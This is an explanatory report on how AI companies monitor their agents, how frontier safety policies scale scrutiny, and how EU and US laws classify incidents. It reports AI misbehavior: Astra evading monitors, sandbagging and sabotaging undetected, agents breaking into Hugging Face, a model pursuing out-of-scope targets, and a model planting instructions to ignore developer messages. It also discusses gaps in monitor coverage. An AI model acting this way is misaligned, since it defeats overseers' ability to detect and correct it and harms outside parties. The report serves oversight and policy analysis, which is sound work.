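The drawback is that a fault in one system can halt a lot of harmless work. If Control Room were available 99.9% of the time, the research that depends on it would stop for almost nine hours a year. But if jobs could continue without a way to stop them, a fault might coincide with an emergency, especially if an agent had caused the fault. For models that can attack computer systems, losing nine hours a year to avoid that risk seems reasonable.

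### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic's Claude Code monitor checks commands before they run, and its other monitors review transcripts of internal agents after the work is done. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week and that people review 50, which implies that a person sees about one flagged transcript in 2,000.

Fifty a week is close to the roughly 46 moderate alerts that OpenAI's system produced in its first months. The companies define flags and alerts differently, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, but both companies seem to use AI to reduce an enormous amount of activity to a few dozen cases a week for people to judge.

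In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web reports that Anthropic supported this position with a 186-page risk report.

In October, METR reviewed the report's case on misalignment. It agreed that low risk was plausible, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring seem weaker than the public evidence suggested.

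METR's reason for accepting the low estimate affects whether a similar estimate would hold for later models. A monitor strong enough to catch one model may also keep a somewhat more capable model safe, but the argument that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic could therefore have been right that it did not need to pause in August, even if its monitors were not good enough for its next models.

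### What outsiders cannot judge

Both companies have explained roughly how their monitoring works, but an outsider cannot estimate from what they have published how often a serious attack would reach someone with the power to stop it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to imitate harmful behavior by an agent. It did not report how many of those transcripts passed the later filters and reached a person.

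People could see a far smaller share of attacks than the first monitor flags. Suppose the first monitor flags 95% of synthetic attacks, and people then review one flagged transcript in 2,000. If the later filters always rank attacks above harmless transcripts, and the flagged attacks don't outnumber the transcripts people review, people will see 95% of all attacks. If the filters do no better than chance, people will see about one attack in 2,100. The real figure is presumably much closer to 95%, since the filters are meant to find attacks, but it can't be worked out from the first monitor's score alone.

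Reviewers also have to recognize the attacks they see. If the first monitor flags 95% of attacks, filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers correctly escalate 70% of the remainder, the whole process catches about 53% (95% × 80% × 70%). A company that published only the 95% figure would make its detection rate look nearly twice as high as it is.

To judge the whole process, an outsider would need to know what share of activity the company monitors in each setting, what share of test attacks reach a person, how many of those the person escalates, and how long detection takes. A monitor that finds every attack a month later might be useful for research but would do little to contain the damage. These results also depend on how realistic the tests are, so outsiders would need to see at least some of the test attacks.

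Companies have a good reason to keep the content of particular tests and the location of gaps in monitoring private. A detailed account of which activity receives little scrutiny could help an attacker, and future models might learn it from public text. This reason is weaker for overall detection rates, which would help outsiders compare systems without revealing where the misses occur.

OpenAI has become more open about individual incidents. On September 16, it published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Such reports can help other developers look for the same problems. But readers cannot tell from them how many incidents the monitors missed, and because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI decides what to disclose.

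The same monitoring also provides evidence about whether models are aligned. In December, OpenAI listed monitoring during training and deployment as one of its three ways of measuring alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A monitor that misses misbehavior therefore fails to stop it and also makes the model look better aligned than it is. If reported incidents fall after a new release, the model may have improved or become harder to monitor, and the company needs separate tests of the monitor to tell which.

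If a company gives outside experts private access, they can answer some of these questions without publishing sensitive details. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of OpenAI's monitoring by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They could read the company's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Their 61-page report to OpenAI dealt mainly with how much agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could in principle interfere with the monitoring.

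The exercise found several new weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR estimated coverage at roughly 75% to 94%. OpenAI had claimed 99.9% in March, but only for coding traffic, so the two figures may describe different kinds of work. As METR's wide range shows, even people who could read the code and question the engineers could not say exactly how much the system covered.

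Such reviews go out of date quickly. The exercise ran from July 21 to August 11 but examined the system only as it stood on or before July 21. By the time METR published its account in late October, OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes or estimated how much the expanded system covers.

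## How do company safety policies raise scrutiny as models become more dangerous?

OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra after concluding that the model might have reached a predefined level of danger. Frontier safety policies all follow this if-then design. A company defines an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. Once a model reaches that capability threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards before continuing to train, use or sell it.

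Raising scrutiny when a model reaches a set threshold lets a company save its most expensive scrutiny for the models that could do the most harm. Staff can also agree on safeguards early, when they have less reason to play down a risk than they would with a finished product waiting for release. But the policy depends heavily on the tests. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, so a failure does not prove that the model lacks the ability. The company therefore needs to start preparing before a model reaches the threshold, and to decide what to do when it cannot tell whether a model has reached it.

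### Anthropic's safety levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little practical help. ASL-3 models would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, so they needed much stronger security and protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later, but promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below.

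Anthropic also planned a safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) to reach the threshold. The faster progress is, the less time this buffer provides. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it takes about five.

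The company struggled to carry out this plan. According to Anthropic's online policy history (2026), it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer and extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

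In the same update, Anthropic stopped applying ASLs to models and used them only for sets of safeguards. A model could then need ASL-3 safeguards for one dangerous ability and weaker ones for another. In March 2025 the company withdrew its promise to define each level's tests in advance because it had found that dangerous abilities do not emerge in clear groups. Two months later it used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, on Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a weapon.

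The threshold for automating AI research became even harder to rule out. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the judgment was "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced its whole safety policy.

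### The four thresholds of version 3

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. The table summarizes version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

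| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, and bug bounties | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
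| **New chemical or biological weapons:** a well-funded team can use a model in place of a world-leading specialist | Apply equally strong safeguards to more kinds of request, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much better protection against theft of the model |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** a model has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deceit that serious sabotage is plausible | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring practices and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
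| **Automated research:** AI replaces or dramatically speeds up large teams of top researchers | Log all critical AI development and have AI analyze the logs; improve security, alignment tests and red-teaming | Make a strong argument that users, thieves, employees and the AI systems themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Each threshold requires a different kind of scrutiny. For weapons, Anthropic mainly examines what customers ask and what the model answers. For misalignment, it has to examine its own agents, because serious sabotage in the near term is most likely to happen inside an AI company, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tested.

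For automated research, Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would collect logs of all critical development work in one place and use AI to look for security threats, suspicious behavior by insiders (including human ones), and training that departs from Claude's published principles. For the industry, Anthropic recommends stronger controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around.

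Anthropic's plan for the misalignment threshold commits the company to describing its monitoring but sets no minimum for how much activity it will monitor or how many flags people will read. The company could therefore carry out the plan with quite limited monitoring, as long as it described that monitoring honestly. It also expects to meet the stricter industry recommendation but does not guarantee this, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

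None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking. The company restricts what its public models will do in cybersecurity, but its policy, unlike OpenAI's, does not make hacking ability a trigger for stronger safeguards.

### From fixed levels to arguments

Under the old policy, Anthropic listed the controls a future model would need. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid, because nobody can specify years ahead which tests or safeguards will work. It uses ASLs only to describe the protection existing models have. For future models, it specifies what a developer should be able to argue but leaves open how to make the case.

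When sabotage first becomes plausible, a developer may be able to argue that the risk is low simply because its models lack the skill to do it unnoticed. METR accepted Anthropic's low estimate of misalignment risk in October 2026 mostly for this reason. As models become more capable, the developer will probably have to rely on code review, limits on what agents can access, monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. Once AI automates much of the research, some of this evidence may come from AI systems, so Anthropic recommends considering whether those systems have manipulated it.

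Anthropic makes its own arguments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. At a minimum, that includes every internal model that does large-scale research without supervision. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If a riskier internal model appears between reports, the company has 30 days from recognizing the risk to publish an analysis, so staff can use the model for weeks before outsiders read anything about it.

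Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the claim that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve. The extra approval is useful because almost any company could excuse a risky release by pointing to a worse competitor.

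Anthropic must obtain a public outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request an outside review of any report, though that review may be private. In a public review, the reviewers read a nearly complete version of the report and publish their criticism. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company is supposed to avoid choosing organizations that depend on its business.

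### Crossing a threshold on a forecast

Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has become about twice as fast, plausibly because of AI's own work.

"Twice as fast" means that AI makes two years' worth of ordinary progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) that year. That is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because a team that does twice as much work may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for more computers.

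Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing this acceleration or by expecting it. On November 10, 2026, the company announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold based on expected progress. It had not concluded that its current models had already produced the required acceleration.

Companies have a good argument for acting on a forecast. If acceleration cuts the time available from ten months to five, a company that waits for proof may not be able to build the logging and security it needs in time. Acting too early would waste some money on logs and staff time, but that loss is small compared with the harm the policy is meant to prevent. However, outsiders will find it hard to check the forecast because it depends on experiments and plans that the company keeps secret.

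It is also unclear which safeguards the announcement triggers. Unless the trust requests a review, the policy ties outside review to particular highly capable models, but a forecast of faster progress does not identify any model. Anthropic could reasonably apply the review to its best current model or wait for the next one, and waiting might mean several months less scrutiny.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

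OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded risk on four levels from low to critical. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had committed not to release any model that posed more than a medium risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that limit with two capability levels, High and Critical, and a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

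OpenAI's safety policy defines High and Critical levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, while a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It also requires them during development of a Critical model, because such a model could do serious damage before any customer used it.

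In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), the critic Zach Stein-Perlman considered the new version clearly better, partly because it covered the risk from misaligned models inside the company. But he thought its safeguards against misalignment were inadequate, and that OpenAI had committed to little because it did not specify how confident it had to be that safeguards worked. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. When a model approached that level 16 months later, the company had to work out much of its response as it went.

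### Astra, the first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition of Critical. A model meets it if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

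Before confirming the classification on September 1, OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools and paused internal work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. If it had waited for confirmation, some of Astra's internal use would have gone unmonitored for another 25 days.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows why a single test would not have been enough to judge the model's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol, its predecessor, and found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox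 and, in the operating system, turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. Reaching the framework's highest level therefore delayed the model's release but did not prevent it. The company at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also began using tools to monitor all public use of Astra for signs of misalignment, and warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

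The new safeguards performed well in OpenAI's tests. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in and planted targets outside the assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

However, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

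In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for higher-severity misbehavior about half as often as they flagged Sol, but part of the drop may be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. The test with planted targets is stronger evidence of better behavior because it measured what the model tried to do. However, a model that recognized the test might also have left the targets alone.

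OpenAI has since changed its practices more than its written policy. In August it announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it had not yet reached its goal of full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. As of early December, it seems not to have published a new framework.

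### Google DeepMind and the limits of monitoring

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and AI research. The company runs tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, which the company reviews before releasing the model. For the thresholds on AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

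Google DeepMind handles misalignment separately and describes its approach as exploratory. It looks for instrumental reasoning, which here means the ability to work out how to get around human control in pursuit of a goal. At level 1, a model understands its situation and can hide its actions well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At level 2, the model could undermine control even with that monitor, and the company treats what to do next as a research problem.

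These levels have the advantage of depending on whether monitoring still works. A model could be good at hiding its intentions but poor at biology and hacking, so it would stay below thresholds for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's findings on Astra suggest that developers should measure how well every new model can hide its intentions.

### The three policies compared

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
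|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Help with chemical or biological weapons, capacity for high-stakes sabotage, or automated research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research; exploratory levels for misalignment |
| **Scrutiny required** | Safeguards for each threshold, and Risk Reports on the remaining danger | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | A safety case; monitoring of written reasoning for models that might evade control |
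| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| **Internal use** | Covered for models with significantly greater misalignment or research risks | Covered at Critical, and in some categories at High | Covered for large-scale use of models that reach the AI research thresholds |

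Each of the three companies sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. The companies also categorize dangers differently, so readers can infer little about one company's models from another's classifications. OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical because of its hacking ability, but a model at Anthropic with the same ability would not cross any threshold for that reason alone.

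### Vague thresholds and late tests

Many of the thresholds depend on words that leave much to judgment. Careful experts could disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice, or how many systems count as "many". A company under pressure to release a model could choose the more convenient reading without technically breaking its policy.

More precise definitions have their own problems. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most exact of its four, with a cost limit and a required rate of progress. But the company revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excluded cases in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is constant or slowing because other sources of improvement are running out.

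Thresholds can also leave dangers out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk, including persuasion, which the company decided to handle outside the framework. He noted that other developers shared several of the faults he found, but he did not think this made the faults less dangerous.

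Anthropic responds to demands for detail by arguing that tests written in advance can miss new dangers or be too strict. Its record partly supports this, since it repeatedly had to replace outdated tests. But flexible rules require more trust in whoever applies them, because a reader can check much more easily whether Anthropic completed a fixed test every three months than whether it made a "strong argument".

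Even a clear threshold doesn't help if the company underestimates a model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company had reserved its closest monitoring for the work it considered most dangerous, and the breach happened during other work. Random audits of work it considered less dangerous might have exposed the mistake sooner.

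The quality of the tests also depends on the people who run them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Rules that companies can rewrite

A company can change its own policy when the policy becomes inconvenient. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft by an employee. This argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company changed its mind about the risk or could not meet the original standard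 in time.

The February 2026 rewrite went further by dropping Anthropic's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that a careful developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do leading safety research. The company says it remains free to pause for any reason and would strongly consider doing so.

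This argument is reasonable if a pause would hand the lead to less careful companies. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up a firm commitment in preparation for a problem it only expected. Every developer can reason the same way, and if each concludes that its own restraint would be pointless, none will slow down, even if all would prefer to do so together.

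OpenAI has a similar provision. AI News reported in 2025 that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One such release could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its own standard.

Anthropic also tries to use competition to raise safety standards. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own work until it can. It will also delay that work if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong safety argument. These commitments may seldom apply because companies keep their best models and safeguards secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met.

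### A proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's leaders have begun to argue that voluntary policies at individual companies are not enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared standards.

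On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed such standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

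As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually appear in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that gives every correct token a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is easy to calculate and leaves little room for dispute, so it would avoid some of the vagueness of current thresholds.

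Perplexity is only indirectly related to danger. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned, through reinforcement learning, to attack computer systems. Better tools can also make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Scores would be comparable only if developers tested their models on the same text and kept that text out of the training data. Perplexity might help developers decide when to run more thorough tests, but it would be a poor substitute for testing whether a model can hack or deceive.

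The proposal also lacks the parts that would make it binding. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of setting no limits. That may be too harsh for an opening proposal, since the companies would have to negotiate the numbers anyway. Until they do, the proposal adds nothing to what each company's own policy requires.

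OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This could become a practical question soon, because Astra can already evade some of OpenAI's monitors when researchers instruct it to. The companies would have to agree on how often a model may escape detection, which tests to use, and who runs them.

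## How do laws assign AI systems and incidents to levels of scrutiny?

Governments have already set some thresholds in law, which companies cannot change. The European Union and California require developers of the most powerful models to manage catastrophic risks and report some incidents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. These laws mostly rely on triggers that are simpler than those in company policies. Examples include the amount of computing used to train a model, the developer's revenue, and the number of people an incident harms.

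### The EU's tiers for uses

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It has four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Monitoring duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | None, because the use is illegal | In force since February 2025, with new bans since December 2, 2026 |
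| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, credit scoring, AI in some medical devices | Automatic logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale, incident reports | Postponed to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | No duty to monitor, but people must learn that they are dealing with AI or its output | In force since August 2026, with extra time for some older systems |
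| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | None | No special rules |

The high-risk tier requires by far the most monitoring. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The developer must design the software to keep logs and must collect data about its performance after the sale. The employer must assign trained people to oversee the software and must keep its logs for at least six months. If the software seems to pose a serious risk, the employer must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities.

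The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the rules were due to apply. They also added prohibitions to the Act. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that since December 2 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

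Sorting AI systems by use directs scrutiny to those that make decisions about people's lives, but it can miss dangerous systems used for ordinary work. The list of high-risk uses does not include coding inside an AI company, even if the coding agent can break into other companies' computers. The four tiers would have required little or no monitoring of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### The EU's separate class for powerful models

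The AI Act partly fills this gap with separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers can estimate this number before training begins. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to learn from it, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6ND operations. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses all of them on each of 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

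The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results or number of users.

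The developer of a model in this class must test it, including by having people attack it, and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for powerful models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

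### How the Code of Practice matches scrutiny to severity

The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show that it meets the Act's requirements in another way.

Under the Code, the depth of an assessment depends on the risk. A developer fully assesses a model before releasing it and runs lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as after a certain amount of training. The full assessment covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and any other systemic risks the developer identifies. Outside experts usually have to test the model too. The developer can skip these tests if it shows the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process,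 or if it cannot find qualified testers.

Each developer also has to define its own risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the company plans for a more dangerous model before it builds one.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents are more uniform. They start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

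| Serious incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. The deadlines seem to reflect urgency more than severity, since a stolen model or a disabled power grid can go on causing harm for days. Developers do not have to finish their investigation by the deadline. They update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

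### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. All these companies must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

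The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
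- evade the control of its developer or user

According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the state's definition excludes risks where the model only repeats information publicly available elsewhere, and it doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage. The definition still covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The law also applies to models that a company uses only internally. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) explains that large developers must review their risk assessments and safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

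Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three involve actual harm: theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires no actual harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

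Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office publishes only anonymized totals once a year, so the public may never learn which company had an incident.

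### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers change it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law now closely follows SB 53 in many respects. It uses the same thresholds for computing and revenue, and similar definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Large developers' frameworks must also cover internal use.

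The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both states allow only 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. The RAISE Act also gives a regulator more room to add detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make and enforce rules.

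Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The United States still has no federal equivalent.

### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026 covers misalignment that these laws may not cover. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to disclose cases that are ready for publication within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12 business days. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer.

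OpenAI's deadlines of six and 12 business days equal eight to ten and 16 to 18 calendar days, which is similar to the legal deadlines for less urgent incidents. But OpenAI discloses incidents to the public, while the laws require reports to a government office. OpenAI also reports behavior that harmed nobody. In one of its first six reports, a model wrote instructions into its own summaries to ignore messages from the developer, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

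The third track generally applies to complex cases involving other organizations, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders may take longest to become public. This delay can be justified, because publishing a security weakness before the victim has fixed it would help attackers. OpenAI can issue an early notice while it investigates, but has not promised to do so in every case.

### An agent breaks into another company

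Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model, and the agent breaks into another company's servers. It reads a few private files, damages nothing, and staff stop it within a day. This resembles the Hugging Face break-in, but with one agent instead of hundreds.

In California, the company probably doesn't have to report the incident, because nobody has died or been injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state reached the same conclusion about the Hugging Face break-in. The answer could change if the agent hid its actions from the company's monitors. The company would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and whether the test had been designed to elicit the deception.

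New York's law would probably give the same result once it takes effect, because it defines an incident similarly, and its 72-hour reporting deadline applies only if the company has something to report.

In the EU, the intrusion may belong in the five-day class for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the company could argue that the breach was not serious. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the Act's definition of a serious incident generally requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The company might also argue that the rules do not cover a model it has not released, but that argument is weaker because the Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Reporting within five days would be the safer choice.

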